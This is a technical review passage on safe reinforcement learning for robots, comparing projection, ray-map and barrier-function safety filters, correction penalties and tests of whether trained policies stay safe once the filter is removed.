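A policy can learn a constraint from a penalty only if its inputs show where the constraint is. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot reaching past a ball. The hand should move right if the ball is just to the left of its path, and left if the ball is just to the right. A policy that sees only the robot's joints and the reference motion gets the same input in both cases until the filter intervenes. It can learn from the penalty that corrections are bad, but not which way to move to avoid them.

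They therefore gave the policy a history of past corrections, the distance to the nearest constraint, the rate of approach, and the constraint's normal and margin in the policy's action coordinates. They then trained it with three penalties, two adapted from *CBF-RL* (2025), which penalizes filter activations and rewards proposals close to the safe action.

The penalty on the correction levels off as the correction grows. If $d$ is the correction's length, measured by its effect on the robot's contact forces, task and posture, the added reward is $e^{-d^2/\sigma^2} - 1$, where $\sigma$ sets the scale. This reward never falls below $-1$, so one huge correction cannot overwhelm the task reward. But its slope is close to zero for both very small and very large corrections, so it gives the policy little guidance when the proposed torque is far outside the safe set. A second penalty, on the amount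 by which the proposed torque violates the barrier condition, provides guidance there.

Mohnot and colleagues' remaining penalty is on the largest constraint relaxation, because the size of the correction doesn't always reflect how dangerous a proposed action is. Their filter may relax a constraint when it cannot satisfy all of them at once, and a more dangerous proposal can then lead to a larger relaxation instead of a larger correction.

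Compared with training under the filter alone, the full method cut the time in violation by 91% for one pretrained tracking policy and by 21% for another, and the filter made smaller corrections. On a real Unitree G1 robot reaching past a ball, the full method completed all ten trials, while an operator had to stop five of the ten baseline trials. These gains come from the new inputs and the penalties together, and the filter remained active throughout.

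## Can other mappings or update rules avoid the zero gradient?

A penalty on the correction supplies a gradient where the projection has removed one. Two other groups of methods are meant to keep the gradient from being lost. The first replaces the projection with a map that sends different proposed actions to different safe actions. The second keeps the projection but does not differentiate it when updating the policy.

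### Shrinking actions along rays

Any safe replacement protects the system, so a filter can use one that suits learning. A ray map picks a point $c$ inside the safe action set and moves each proposal along the line that joins it to $c$. Let $b$ be the point where the ray from $c$ through the proposal leaves the safe set. Radial squashing, which Kasaura and colleagues introduced in their benchmark, executes

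$$\bar u = c + \tanh\left(\frac{\|u-c\|}{\|b-c\|}\right)(b-c).$$

The hyperbolic tangent rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it, so the executed action always lies between $c$ and $b$.

Take the unit disc as the safe set and its centre as $c$. A proposal at distance $r$ from the centre leads to an action at distance $\tanh r$ in the same direction. The map therefore multiplies a small outward step by $1 - \tanh^2 r$ and a small sideways step by $\tanh(r)/r$. For the proposal $(2, 0)$, this gives

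$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.07 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With the closest-point projection, the two entries were 0 and 0.5. Some of the normal signal now survives, though only 7% of it.

The linear ray mask, another ray map, scales every point on a ray by the same factor. If the machine accepts actions up to a distance of 3, the mask divides every proposal by 3, so $M = I/3$ everywhere. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that in such a case the gradient shrinks only along the ray. This is true in polar coordinates, but in the action's own coordinates the gradient shrinks equally in every direction.

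| Map onto the unit disc | Proposal at 0.5: executed distance | Proposal at 0.5: outward, sideways response | Proposal at 2: executed distance | Proposal at 2: outward, sideways response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest-point projection | 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0.5 |
| Radial squashing | 0.46 | 0.79, 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.07, 0.48 |
| Linear ray mask | 0.17 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Radial squashing frees the robot's stuck proposal, but slowly. Suppose safe speeds towards the wall run from $-3$ to 1, so that $c = -1$, and the best speed is 0.5. The map turns a proposal of 3 into an executed speed of 0.93, and the gradient there is about $-0.06$. With a step size of 0.1, the executed speed takes a little over 200 updates to come within 0.05 of the best one. If the best speed is 2 instead, the robot should move at the limit of 1, but the map never reaches it. The proposal keeps growing, and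 by the time the robot moves at 0.99, only 1% of the critic's gradient reaches the proposal.

The α-projection of Sanket and colleagues (2020) is a related map that leaves safe proposals unchanged and moves unsafe ones along the ray to $b$. All unsafe proposals on one ray share an executed action, so the Jacobian is still zero along that ray. It is zero in only that direction, even near a corner, where the Jacobian of the closest-point projection can be zero in every direction. When the action has a single component, the whole Jacobian is zero for unsafe proposals.

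### Why safe proposals have to change

Walter and colleagues require a safeguard to map every action to a safe one and to have at least a generalized derivative everywhere. Ideally, the map should also be continuously differentiable with a full-rank Jacobian, intervene rarely, and be quick to compute. Projection intervenes only on unsafe actions, but its Jacobian loses rank for those actions. A ray mask has a full-rank Jacobian wherever it is differentiable, but it alters almost every action.

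No filter can have all of these properties if "rarely" means that safe actions stay unchanged. The Jacobian just inside the boundary is then the identity. A continuously differentiable map has almost the same Jacobian just outside, so it would send a proposal slightly beyond the boundary to an unsafe action that is also slightly beyond it. A smooth filter therefore has to shrink some safe proposals to leave room in the safe set for the unsafe ones.

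Altering safe proposals does not by itself lower the best achievable return, as long as some proposal still leads to each safe action. The linear mask meets this condition, and radial squashing comes arbitrarily close to meeting it. But altering safe proposals makes the policy's task harder, because the points $c$ and $b$ move with the state. The same proposal can therefore produce different actions in different states, even if it was already safe in all of them.

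The filter also has to compute $c$. For linear constraints, Kasaura and colleagues use the Chebyshev centre, the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the safe set. They store it in the replay buffer because recomputing it for every training sample takes too long.

### Gauge maps, ray masks and a 2026 variant

In *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) get the interior point from a linear controller $Kx$. They first compute this controller together with an invariant set that it keeps the system in. Whenever the state is inside the invariant set, the controller's action is an interior point of the safe action set.

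The network outputs a vector $v$ whose components lie between $-1$ and 1. After shifting the safe action set so that $Kx$ is at the origin, write its constraints as $F_i^\top w \le g_i$. The gauge of $v$ is the factor by which one must scale the shifted set for $v$ to lie exactly on its boundary:

$$\gamma(v) = \max_i \frac{F_i^\top v}{g_i}, \qquad \bar u = Kx + \frac{\|v\|_\infty}{\gamma(v)}\, v.$$

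Here $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute component. An output on the face of the box maps to the boundary of the safe set, and an output halfway to the face maps to a point halfway to the boundary. The map is one-to-one, and computing it at run time requires only a maximum over the constraints, without solving an optimization problem. However, a hyperbolic tangent or similar function has to keep the network's output inside the box, and its slope approaches zero near the faces, so the network's last layer still makes the gradient weak near the boundary.

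Tabas and Zhang used the map with DDPG to regulate frequency in a simulated power grid with nine buses (connection points). The learned policy cost less to operate than robust linear controllers with the same safety guarantee, and it outperformed DDPG trained with penalties for violations.

The linear ray mask comes from *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024), which compares three ways of restricting a PPO policy to a convex set of actions. The ray mask and the generator mask did best on four benchmarks. In the generator mask, the policy chooses coefficients for the generators of a zonotope, so it suits only sets of that shape. The third mask, which samples from a distribution on the allowed set, performed worse and took longer. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) adds that this mask's random-walk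 sampling prevents differentiating through the samples, which SAC needs to do.

Radial squashing treats all action components together. Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, squash each joint of a robot separately. Their constraint limits how far joint $i$'s command may change in one step, by $\delta_i$, so the safe set is a box around the previous command. Away from the joint's position limits, the new command is the previous one plus

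$$\delta_i \frac{u_i}{\sqrt{1+u_i^2}}, \quad \text{with slope} \quad \frac{\delta_i}{(1+u_i^2)^{3/2}}.$$

They tested their method on four simulated robots with SAC and TD3, under tight limits that differed between joints. It had the highest average return in all eight cases. Its lead was large on the four-legged Ant with TD3 (4,260 ± 176, compared with 2,917 ± 289 for clipping with a critic that accounts for the clipping). Its lead was negligible on HalfCheetah with SAC (4,290 ± 682, compared with 4,205 ± 231 for the same method with a hyperbolic tangent).

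Liao and colleagues credit the slower decay of their function's slope. At $u_i = 5$, their function passes 0.75% of the maximum signal, while the hyperbolic tangent passes only 0.02%. But when both functions produce the same executed action, at 99% of the limit, the hyperbolic tangent passes more, 2% compared with 0.3%. Their function helps when proposals drift far out, and they also penalize the size of the network's output to stop that drift. With the smallest penalty weight they tried, the return on Ant fell by about 20% under loose limits.

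Their spherical baseline did badly (1,246 on Ant with TD3), but this result does not apply to radial squashing as Kasaura and colleagues defined it. The original formula uses the distance to the boundary along each ray, so it covers the whole box, while the baseline covers only a ball inside it.

### Frank–Wolfe updates

Lin and colleagues keep the closest-point projection and change how the policy learns. Their method, Neural Frank–Wolfe Policy Optimization (NFWPO), borrows from an optimization algorithm of 1956 that never steps outside the permitted set. The critic trains on executed actions. For each state in a batch, the actor's update has four steps:

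1. Project the proposal $u$ to get $\bar u$, and compute the critic's gradient $g$ there.
2. Find the safe action $z$ that lies farthest in the direction of $g$, meaning the one with the largest $g^\top z$.
3. Set a target part of the way from the executed action to $z$: $\tilde u = \bar u + \alpha(z - \bar u)$.
4. Treat the target as a fixed label and take one gradient step to reduce $\|\pi_\theta(x) - \tilde u\|^2$.

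The projection serves only to compute the target, so its Jacobian never enters the update.

In the robot example, the safe speeds run from $-3$ to 1, the proposal is 3 and the best speed is 0.5. The executed speed is 1, where the critic's slope is $-1$, so $z = -3$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the target is 0.8. If each update moves the proposal a fifth of the way to the target, the proposal enters the safe set after 11 updates. If the best speed is 2 instead, the slope is positive and $z = 1$, so the target is 1 and the proposal settles there, at the best safe speed.

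The slope of the regression loss shows why this works:

$$\nabla_u \|u - \tilde u\|^2 = 2(u - \bar u) - 2\alpha(z - \bar u).$$

The first term is the gradient of a squared penalty on the correction, with weight 1. The second pushes the policy towards a better safe action, and no Jacobian removes its normal component. NFWPO thus combines a penalty with a gradient that bypasses the projection, although Lin and colleagues do not describe it this way.

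The step towards $z$ does not shrink when the critic's gradient does, so with a constant $\alpha$ the robot's speed hovers around 0.5 instead of settling there. When there are finitely many states, each with its own action, Lin and colleagues use a step size proportional to the Frank–Wolfe gap, $g^\top(z - \bar u)$, which measures the largest first-order gain still available from a safe move. They prove that the policy then never gets worse and that the gap approaches zero. The gap is 4 at the action where the robot got stuck, so this algorithm would not stop there.

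NFWPO outperformed every baseline in the paper's experiments. In the communication network it scored 13,771, compared with 1,668 for DDPG with a projection layer and 9,010 for DDPG with a reward penalty. On HalfCheetah with limited power it scored 6,513, compared with 1,399 for the projection layer and 4,874 for SAC with projected actions. Its proposed actions broke the HalfCheetah constraint in only 3% of steps. All the DDPG baselines trained their critics on executed actions, so the experiments did not compare NFWPO with the simple alternative of DDPG with a critic that takes proposed actions.

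### Both approaches in the robotics benchmark

Kasaura and colleagues included that alternative two years later. They built every method in this table on TD3, including NFWPO. The "extra torque limit" is a quadratic constraint that depends on the joint angles.

| Task and constraint | Filter in the environment | Same, with penalty | NFWPO | α-projection | Radial squashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
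| Reacher, torques inside a small disc | 17.81 ± 0.33 | 19.70 ± 0.30 | 19.70 ± 0.33 | 18.46 ± 0.86 | 18.76 ± 0.37 |
| HalfCheetah, total power at most 20 | 8255 ± 474 | 8475 ± 426 | 6213 ± 216 | 9165 ± 212 | 8736 ± 315 |
| Hopper, total power and extra torque limit | 3179 ± 30 | 3261 ± 34 | 1785 ± 316 | 3260 ± 26 | 3251 ± 26 |
| Walker, positive power at most 10 | 4460 ± 84 | 4898 ± 155 | 4454 ± 51 | 4071 ± 190 | 4341 ± 146 |
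| Walker, total power and extra torque limit | 3959 ± 77 | 4102 ± 100 | 3408 ± 300 | 3377 ± 37 | 3467 ± 65 |

NFWPO did well on Reacher, but on the walking and running robots it never clearly beat the filter in the environment, and it fell well behind on two of them. Its advantage in the earlier study therefore came partly from weak baselines. The ray maps beat the plain baseline on HalfCheetah and lost to it on Walker. Kasaura and colleagues could also run the projection layer when they used small batches. In those runs, both ray maps averaged higher than the layer on all three of these robots, but the lead was clear only for radial squashing on Walker (4,013 ± 137 against 2,837 ± 431).

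Another advantage of radial squashing, in principle, is that it is one-to-one, so a Gaussian policy's executed action keeps an ordinary probability density, which SAC can use for its entropy bonus. The α-projection puts probability on the boundary, so the algorithm has to integrate the density along each ray. On Reacher with the disc, however, SAC did worse with radial squashing than with the filter in the environment (15.69 against 18.84), and Kasaura and colleagues could not explain why.

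Neither family has replaced the closest-point projection. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still trains its policy end to end through a differentiable projection onto a convex set.

### Repeated corrections

The Unrolling Safety Layer (USL) also changes both the correction and the update, for systems whose dynamics are unknown. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, train a second critic $q_c(x,u)$ to predict the discounted number of future violations, and call an action safe if this prediction is at most $\delta = 0.1$. The policy minimizes

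$$\mathbb{E}\left[-q(x,\pi_\theta(x)) + \kappa \max\left(0,\ q_c(x,\pi_\theta(x)) - \delta\right)\right], \qquad \kappa = 5.$$

Before the system acts, USL moves the policy's action down the slope of $q_c$ in steps until the prediction is acceptable. It scales each step so that the component with the steepest slope changes by 0.05, and it takes at most 20 steps.

The loss supplies an inward gradient wherever the policy's own output is unsafe, so the policy does not depend on a derivative through the correction. That derivative would also be misleading. At the robot's wall, a proposal of 1.32 needs seven steps and ends at 0.97, while 1.34 also needs seven and ends at 0.99, so the local slope is 1. But 1.36 needs eight steps and ends at 0.96. Over a longer range, the executed speed only moves back and forth between 0.95 and 1. The layer is also limited to 20 steps, so it can lower a speed by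 at most 1, which would leave a proposal of 3 unsafe.

On six simulated tasks with five random seeds each, USL had fewer violations after training than the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. In one task, an ant robot exceeded its speed limit in 0.63% of steps with USL, 12.73% with the safety layer and 95.34% with plain TD3. USL sometimes had a lower reward, however. In a navigation task, its reward was 6.36 with a violation rate of 1.49%, while the safety layer's was 13.64 with a violation rate of 5.17%. The comparison put the safety layer at a disadvantage, because it fits a linear model to a measured quantity such as a distance, and here it had to fit a signal that was 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

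Zhang and colleagues also removed each part of USL in turn. On the ant task, the violation rate was 5.05% when they trained the policy with a penalty in its loss but left out the corrections, and 38.87% when they used the corrections without the penalty. Most of the benefit therefore came from the penalty.

### Gradients through a simulator

When a policy is trained by differentiating the reward through a simulator, as in Walter and colleagues' work, the gradient also includes how an early action affects later rewards through the states it leads to. The policy chooses later actions based on those states, and each of these actions also passes through the filter, so the projection Jacobians of successive steps multiply.

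Suppose the robot's state is its last executed velocity, and the policy proposes the same velocity again. At the first step the wall limits the speed to the right, and at the second a limit on forward speed is active. Then the signal from the second step back to the first proposal contains

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

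Two projections that each remove one direction of the gradient remove both when combined. A ray map avoids an exact zero, but its scaling factors also multiply across steps. Ten steps with a factor of $1/3$ shrink the gradient to about $1/59{,}000$ of its original size.

Real systems are less extreme, because momentum carries part of an action's effect forward without passing through the policy. But simulator gradients also lack a learned critic's errors, and those errors can accidentally move a proposal off a plateau. The algorithm in these experiments, SHAC (short-horizon actor-critic), limits the length of the product by differentiating through a short stretch of simulation and using a critic for everything after that.

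Walter and colleagues trained SHAC on pendulum, quadrotor and energy management tasks similar to those of Markgraf and colleagues. The table shows average returns over ten runs, excluding runs that failed to converge. The number of excluded runs is in brackets.

| Task | No safeguard | Projection | Linear ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −8 (1) | −8 (2) | −8 (0) |
| Quadrotor | −157 (0) | −333 (0) | −251 (0) |
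| Energy management | −114,164 (1) | −89,167 (0) | −8,793 (0) |

On the quadrotor, where the best actions are mostly safe, both safeguards slowed learning. Projection had the lower average, but the two safeguards' confidence intervals overlap. On the pendulum, two runs failed with projection and one failed without a safeguard, which is weak evidence that projection does harm. In energy management, the ray mask was far better than no safeguard. Walter and colleagues suggest that the ray mask's smaller gradients steadied learning in a noisy task. If so, a lower learning rate might also have helped.

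They then altered the gradients and the ray mask itself:

- **Penalty on the correction.** With projection, this brought the quadrotor's performance level with unsafeguarded training. With the ray mask it helped less, perhaps because the mask corrects safe actions too, so the penalty always pulls towards the centre.
- **Passthrough.** The ray mask still changes the action, but the backward pass replaces its Jacobian with the identity. This closed the gap on the quadrotor, but two, one and two runs failed on the three tasks.
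- **Hyperbolic ray mask.** This is radial squashing, rescaled so that the largest acceptable proposal reaches the boundary. It changes safe actions less than the linear mask but passes little gradient outside the safe set. On its own it learned worse policies than projection in the two balancing tasks. With a penalty, it was the best safeguard on the quadrotor, and all its runs converged on every task.

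Passthrough can also lead to the wrong action when the best action is unsafe. Let the safe set be $|u_1| \le 1$, $|u_2| \le 2$, with its centre at the origin, and let the value be the negative squared distance from $(3, 1.5)$. The best safe action is $(1, 1.5)$. Passthrough moves the proposal until it lies on the ray from the origin through $(3, 1.5)$, and the filter then executes $(1, 0.5)$, where that ray crosses the boundary. The value there is $-5$, compared with $-4$ at the best safe action.

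Walter and colleagues also tested a second version of the linear ray mask that leaves safe actions unchanged. Its return was lower than the first version's on the quadrotor (−432 versus −251) and in energy management (−79,594 versus −8,793). They conclude that smoothness matters more for learning than rare intervention. The two versions also placed the centre differently, which may account for part of the gap on these tasks. On the pendulum, where both could find the exact centre, they reached the same return.

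## Does the trained policy still depend on its filter?

Most of the experiments so far scored a policy by its return with the filter running. That score shows how well the policy and the filter work together, but not whether the policy would stay safe on its own.

### Measuring dependence

Start the robot one metre from the wall, with a speed limit equal to the remaining distance, and compare three policies. With the filter on, all three execute the same speeds and earn the same return, whatever the task rewards. They differ only when the filter is off:

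| Proposed speed | Steps corrected | First correction | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the distance | None | 0 | Approaches the wall but never touches it |
| Distance plus 0.01 | All | 0.01 | Touches the wall after 4.6 s, at 0.01 m/s |
| Always 3 | All | 2 | Hits the wall after 0.33 s, at 3 m/s |

The intervention rate, the share of steps where the filter changes the action, distinguishes the fully safe policy from the other two, but only the size of the correction can tell the harmless overshoot from the crash.

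Both numbers come from states that the system visits with the filter on. Without the filter, the system may reach states that the policy never encountered in training. The most direct measurement is therefore a removal test, which runs the trained policy without the filter and records its violations and return, though such a test can damage a real machine.

Loosening the filter is a gentler test. In the earlier example with a best speed of 0.5, the policy was stuck proposing a speed of 3, which the filter reduced to 1, giving a value of $-0.25$. Raising the limit to 2 lets the robot move at 2, and the value falls to $-2.25$. A policy that had learned to propose 0.5 would not be affected.

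Adding a filter for the first time at deployment instead measures how much return a policy loses when the filter corrects its actions.

### Why unsafe proposals persist

Without a penalty for triggering the filter, a policy gains nothing by proposing a safe action instead of an unsafe one that the filter projects to it. If the best safe action lies on the boundary of the safe set, the policy may settle on any of the unsafe proposals that project to it. No other proposal projects to an action inside the boundary, so if the best action lies there, a policy that learns this action stops triggering the filter even without a penalty.

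Training may not produce a policy that proposes safe actions, even when the best action is safe. In Markgraf and colleagues' single-state quadrotor test, the best action was safe, but without a penalty the policy's proposed actions never entered the safe set.

An older benchmark in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* measured the intervention rates of trained policies. It covered five algorithms on a pendulum and a quadrotor, with ten random seeds each. Intervention rates were close to zero on the pendulum without a penalty, but the projection intervened much more often on the quadrotor. The table gives average rates over 30 deployment episodes. DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network.

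| Algorithm | Type of action | No penalty | Constant penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Continuous | 47% | 44% |
| SAC | Continuous | 52% | 49% |
| TD3 | Continuous | 26% | 26% |
| PPO | From a finite list | 46% | 2% |
| DQN | From a finite list | 12% | 0% |

The penalty was the same for corrections of any size. It almost eliminated interventions for algorithms that choose from a finite list of actions but made little difference for those with continuous actions. This is probably because a constant penalty lowers the whole plateau equally, leaving it flat. An algorithm with a finite list doesn't need a slope because it can compare actions one by one.

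The intervention rate also depends on how the filter replaces unsafe actions. In the benchmark, SAC's rate without a penalty was 52% when the filter projected unsafe actions and 5% when it replaced them with random safe ones. According to the paper, projecting an action onto the boundary often leaves few safe actions at the next step, so one correction can lead to another. The filter stayed on in all these tests, so the rates do not show how the policies would have behaved without it.

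### Removing the filter from a quadrotor

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested their policies without the filter. They used PPO to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, along a three-dimensional figure eight in five seconds. Each of the 250 steps earned a reward of at most 1, which fell as the aircraft moved away from the reference path. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so following the path perfectly would have violated them. The predictive filter planned 20 steps ahead.

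Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied three changes to ordinary training: filtering the actions, penalizing the squared correction, and using safe resets, which start an episode only from a state where the filter can find a safe plan. They trained policies with every combination of these changes, using five random seeds, and tested them from 100 starting states. Safe resets clearly improved learning speed and final return, and all three changes together gave the highest return. Ordinary training needed 2.5 times as many steps as this combination to pass a return of 200.

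They then varied the penalty weight and tested each policy with and without the filter. In the table, "filtered" training includes all three changes. The other policies trained with either no penalty or a fixed penalty for each violation.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, no penalty | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 |
| Unfiltered, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 |
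| Unfiltered, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 ± 15.6 | 206.8 ± 14.6 |
| Filtered, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 |
| Filtered, correction weight 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 |
| Filtered, correction weight 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 |
| Filtered, correction weight 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 |

The policies trained with weights of 0.1 and 10 differed by 2 points with the filter on and by about 200 without it.

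Without the filter, all the policies violated constraints, even those that kept their return, although heavier penalties reduced the number of violations. At a penalty weight of 10, the average return did not change, but its standard deviation rose from 14 to 50, so some flights went much worse.

The collapse at low weights may have two causes, which the removal test does not separate. The policies may have kept proposing actions that the filter had to correct. The filter and the safe resets also kept the aircraft out of unsafe states during training, so the policies had little chance to learn how to recover from them. About 0.2% of steps in filtered training violated a constraint, compared with 83% in unfiltered training without a penalty.

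Policies trained without the filter or a violation penalty lost 22 points of return when the filter was switched on after training. Some loss was unavoidable because the limits exclude part of the path. But the best policy trained with the filter scored 214.1 under the same filter, so about 14 of the 22 points were avoidable. Some of the rest may have been avoidable too, since 214.1 is not a proven maximum.

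Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew a real Crazyflie along a flat figure eight, five times per policy, with the filter on. The maximum return was 375. The policy trained without the filter or a violation penalty scored 263.5. A policy trained without the filter but with a penalty of 1 scored 311.7, close to the 316.1 of the best policy trained with the filter. In this simpler task, penalizing violations during training prepared the policy for the filter nearly as well as training with the filter did. These flights do not show how the policies trained with the filter would have flown without it.

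### Training for deployment without a filter

*CBF-RL* uses the filter only in training and aims to produce a policy that is safe without it. A barrier filter corrects the policy's actions, and a barrier-based reward penalizes the policy for proposing unsafe ones. The filter applies a continuous-time barrier condition at discrete simulation steps, which can introduce a small error. The paper proves that, under some conditions, the resulting error in the safety bound goes to zero as the time step shrinks.

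In the paper's simulated test, an agent chose its velocity and had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The start, goal and obstacles were random. Four kinds of policy, all trained with PPO, were each tested in 1,000 environments.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
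| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The two policies trained with the filter again looked almost identical while it was on. When it was removed, the one trained without the barrier reward did worse than the policy trained with neither the filter nor the barrier reward. This is probably because the ordinary reward already penalized collisions, so the policy trained with neither could learn from them. The filter prevented the collisions from which the filter-only policy could have learned to avoid obstacles.

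The barrier reward accounts for nearly all the success without a filter. Also training with the filter raised that success rate by only 0.8 points, which is within the sampling error of 1,000 tests. The filter did make training faster and safer, and it may also have made the policy more robust. With random disturbances added to the motion, success without the filter was 91.7% for the combined method and 87.6% for the reward alone. The paper does not report how much these rates vary between training runs.

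The combined method reduced dependence but did not eliminate it. Removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

*CBF-RL* tested trained policies without a filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot avoided obstacles even when its velocity command pointed at them, and it climbed indoor and outdoor stairs. On steps 0.3 metres high, it succeeded with the policy trained by the combined method, but caught its feet and stumbled with a policy trained without the barrier terms. These demonstrations show that such a policy can work on a real robot, but not how often it fails, because the paper gives no trial counts. The paper also did not repeat the runs with a filter for comparison.

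### Storing corrections in a second network

A controller can also learn the corrections without changing the task policy's proposals. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) do this in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*. They train a second network, written here as $c(x)$, to reproduce the barrier filter's past corrections. The controller adds its output to the proposal before the filter checks the sum:

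$$\bar u = \Phi(x,\ u + c(x)).$$

Suppose the robot's policy proposes a speed of 3 where the limit is 1, and the second network has learned a correction of $-1.9$. The sum is 1.1, so the filter only has to remove 0.1. If the filter failed, the robot would move at 1.1 instead of 3.

The task policy still proposes 3, so the correction is 2 when measured from the policy's own output but only 0.1 when measured from the sum. A test that removes the filter should therefore state whether it keeps the second network. That network also reproduces old corrections, so it can be wrong if the constraint changes. If the limit rose to 3, a proposal of 3 would be safe, but the robot would still move at 1.1 until the network or the policy adapted.

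According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the second network is mainly meant to save computation. The shifted action is often already safe, in which case the controller doesn't need to solve the projection. The filter remains in place to guarantee safety when the prediction is wrong. The method learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning on a pendulum and a car-following task, but that is not evidence that the controller would be safe without the filter.

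### When dependence is harmless

Dependence on the filter need not be a problem if the same valid filter always runs. Oh and colleagues' theorem applies to the policy combined with a perfect filter and does not require the policy to be safe alone. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues take the same view and recommend keeping the filter.

Their results support this view in simulation. No policy violated a constraint in the final tests with the filter on, and the policy with the highest filtered return was among those that depended most on the filter. The policy with a weight of 100 kept its return when the filter was removed, but with the filter on it scored 12 points less than the best policy. If the filter is sure to run, a designer has little reason to accept the lower return.

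A small change in the filter may also do little harm. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies with a filter that compared only the next action with the policy's proposal, then deployed them with one that also considered the action after that, which made the control smoother. The policies still performed well, but the change affected only how the filter chose among safe actions and left the limits it enforced the same.

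### When dependence is dangerous

A filter can fail because its optimization problem has no solution. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that small numerical errors caused such failures in its projection experiments, so its programs had to fall back on an earlier solution or a backup controller. A program that instead executed the policy's raw proposal would run the same unfiltered actions that a removal test measures. On the simulated quadrotor, removing the filter for a whole flight reduced the result from 212.6 to 11.2, although a brief failure would do less damage.

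A filter can also run normally when its model is wrong. For the real Crazyflie, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues excluded the largest errors as outliers and set the filter's error bound to 0.0515. The largest error was 0.1267, so the formal guarantee did not cover all the errors they observed.

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* tests a filter with a much worse model, a linear one learned from data. The filter adds a safety margin for prediction errors and penalizes proposals that violate its barrier condition. With the filter running, two simulated robots exceeded their forward speed limit in 37.0% (Walker) and 82.8% (HalfCheetah) of steps. The linear model could not predict the sudden changes in velocity when a foot hit the ground. The filter often found no action that satisfied its condition, so it relaxed the constraint.

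On Walker, a version of SAC that had no filter but increased its penalty when measured violations were too frequent did much better. It exceeded the limit in only 3.3% of steps, with a similar return. But on HalfCheetah the same method exceeded the limit in 97.7% of steps, so learning from violations is not a reliable substitute for a filter.

The same paper shows why a low intervention rate can be misleading. With one setting on Walker, the filter intervened in only 6.2% of steps, yet the robot exceeded the speed limit in 84.5% of all steps. The filter relaxed its constraint instead of correcting the actions. This result comes from a single training run.

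In a simpler task, where a cart had to follow a reference while balancing a pole, the intervention rate fell to about 0.02%, with no violations. The paper concludes that the policy had internalized the constraint but did not test it without the filter. The reported minimum barrier value of about 1.8 is also puzzling, because the distance to the nearer of two limits at ±0.2 metres cannot exceed 0.2. Unless the program rescaled the positions, the filter may have used wider limits than the paper states, which would also make interventions rare.

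A policy that no longer depends on its filter can still have learned the filter's errors. When training penalizes corrections, the policy learns the constraint as the filter computes it. If the robot's filter places the wall half a metre too far away, a policy can avoid every correction and still hit the wall. Penalizing measured violations avoids this problem, but the policy can learn from that penalty only if violations occur in training.

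## Can the barrier function be learned together with the policy?

In most of the experiments so far, the designer fixed the filter in advance. Training can adjust both the policy and the filter, for instance to make the filter less cautious. A CBF-QP filter has four parts that can be learned: the barrier function $h$, the rate function $\alpha$ that limits how fast $h$ may fall, the weights that define the "closest" action, and the model of the system's dynamics.

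### How each part moves the executed action

Take a linear rate function, so that $\alpha$ is now a single number and the barrier condition reads $L_f h + L_g h\,u \ge -\alpha h$. Here $L_f h = \nabla h^\top f$ and $L_g h = \nabla h^\top g$ are the usual short forms. If a proposal $u$ violates the condition, the filter executes

$$\bar u = u - \frac{L_f h + L_g h\,u + \alpha h}{\|L_g h\|^2}\,(L_g h)^\top.$$

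Only one term contains $\alpha$, so the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \bar u}{\partial \alpha} = -\frac{h\,(L_g h)^\top}{\|L_g h\|^2}.$$

The vector $(L_g h)^\top$ is the direction in which the action raises $h$ fastest. Raising $\alpha$ therefore moves the executed action outward along the normal, the direction in which the policy's own gradient is zero. For the robot at distance $h$ from the wall, the executed speed is $\alpha h$, and its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is $h$.

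The derivative is zero when the filter is inactive, because the executed action is then the same as the proposed one. It is also zero at $h = 0$, where the condition prevents $h from decreasing regardless of $\alpha$. The slope $\alpha$ therefore affects how quickly the system may approach the boundary, but not where the boundary is.

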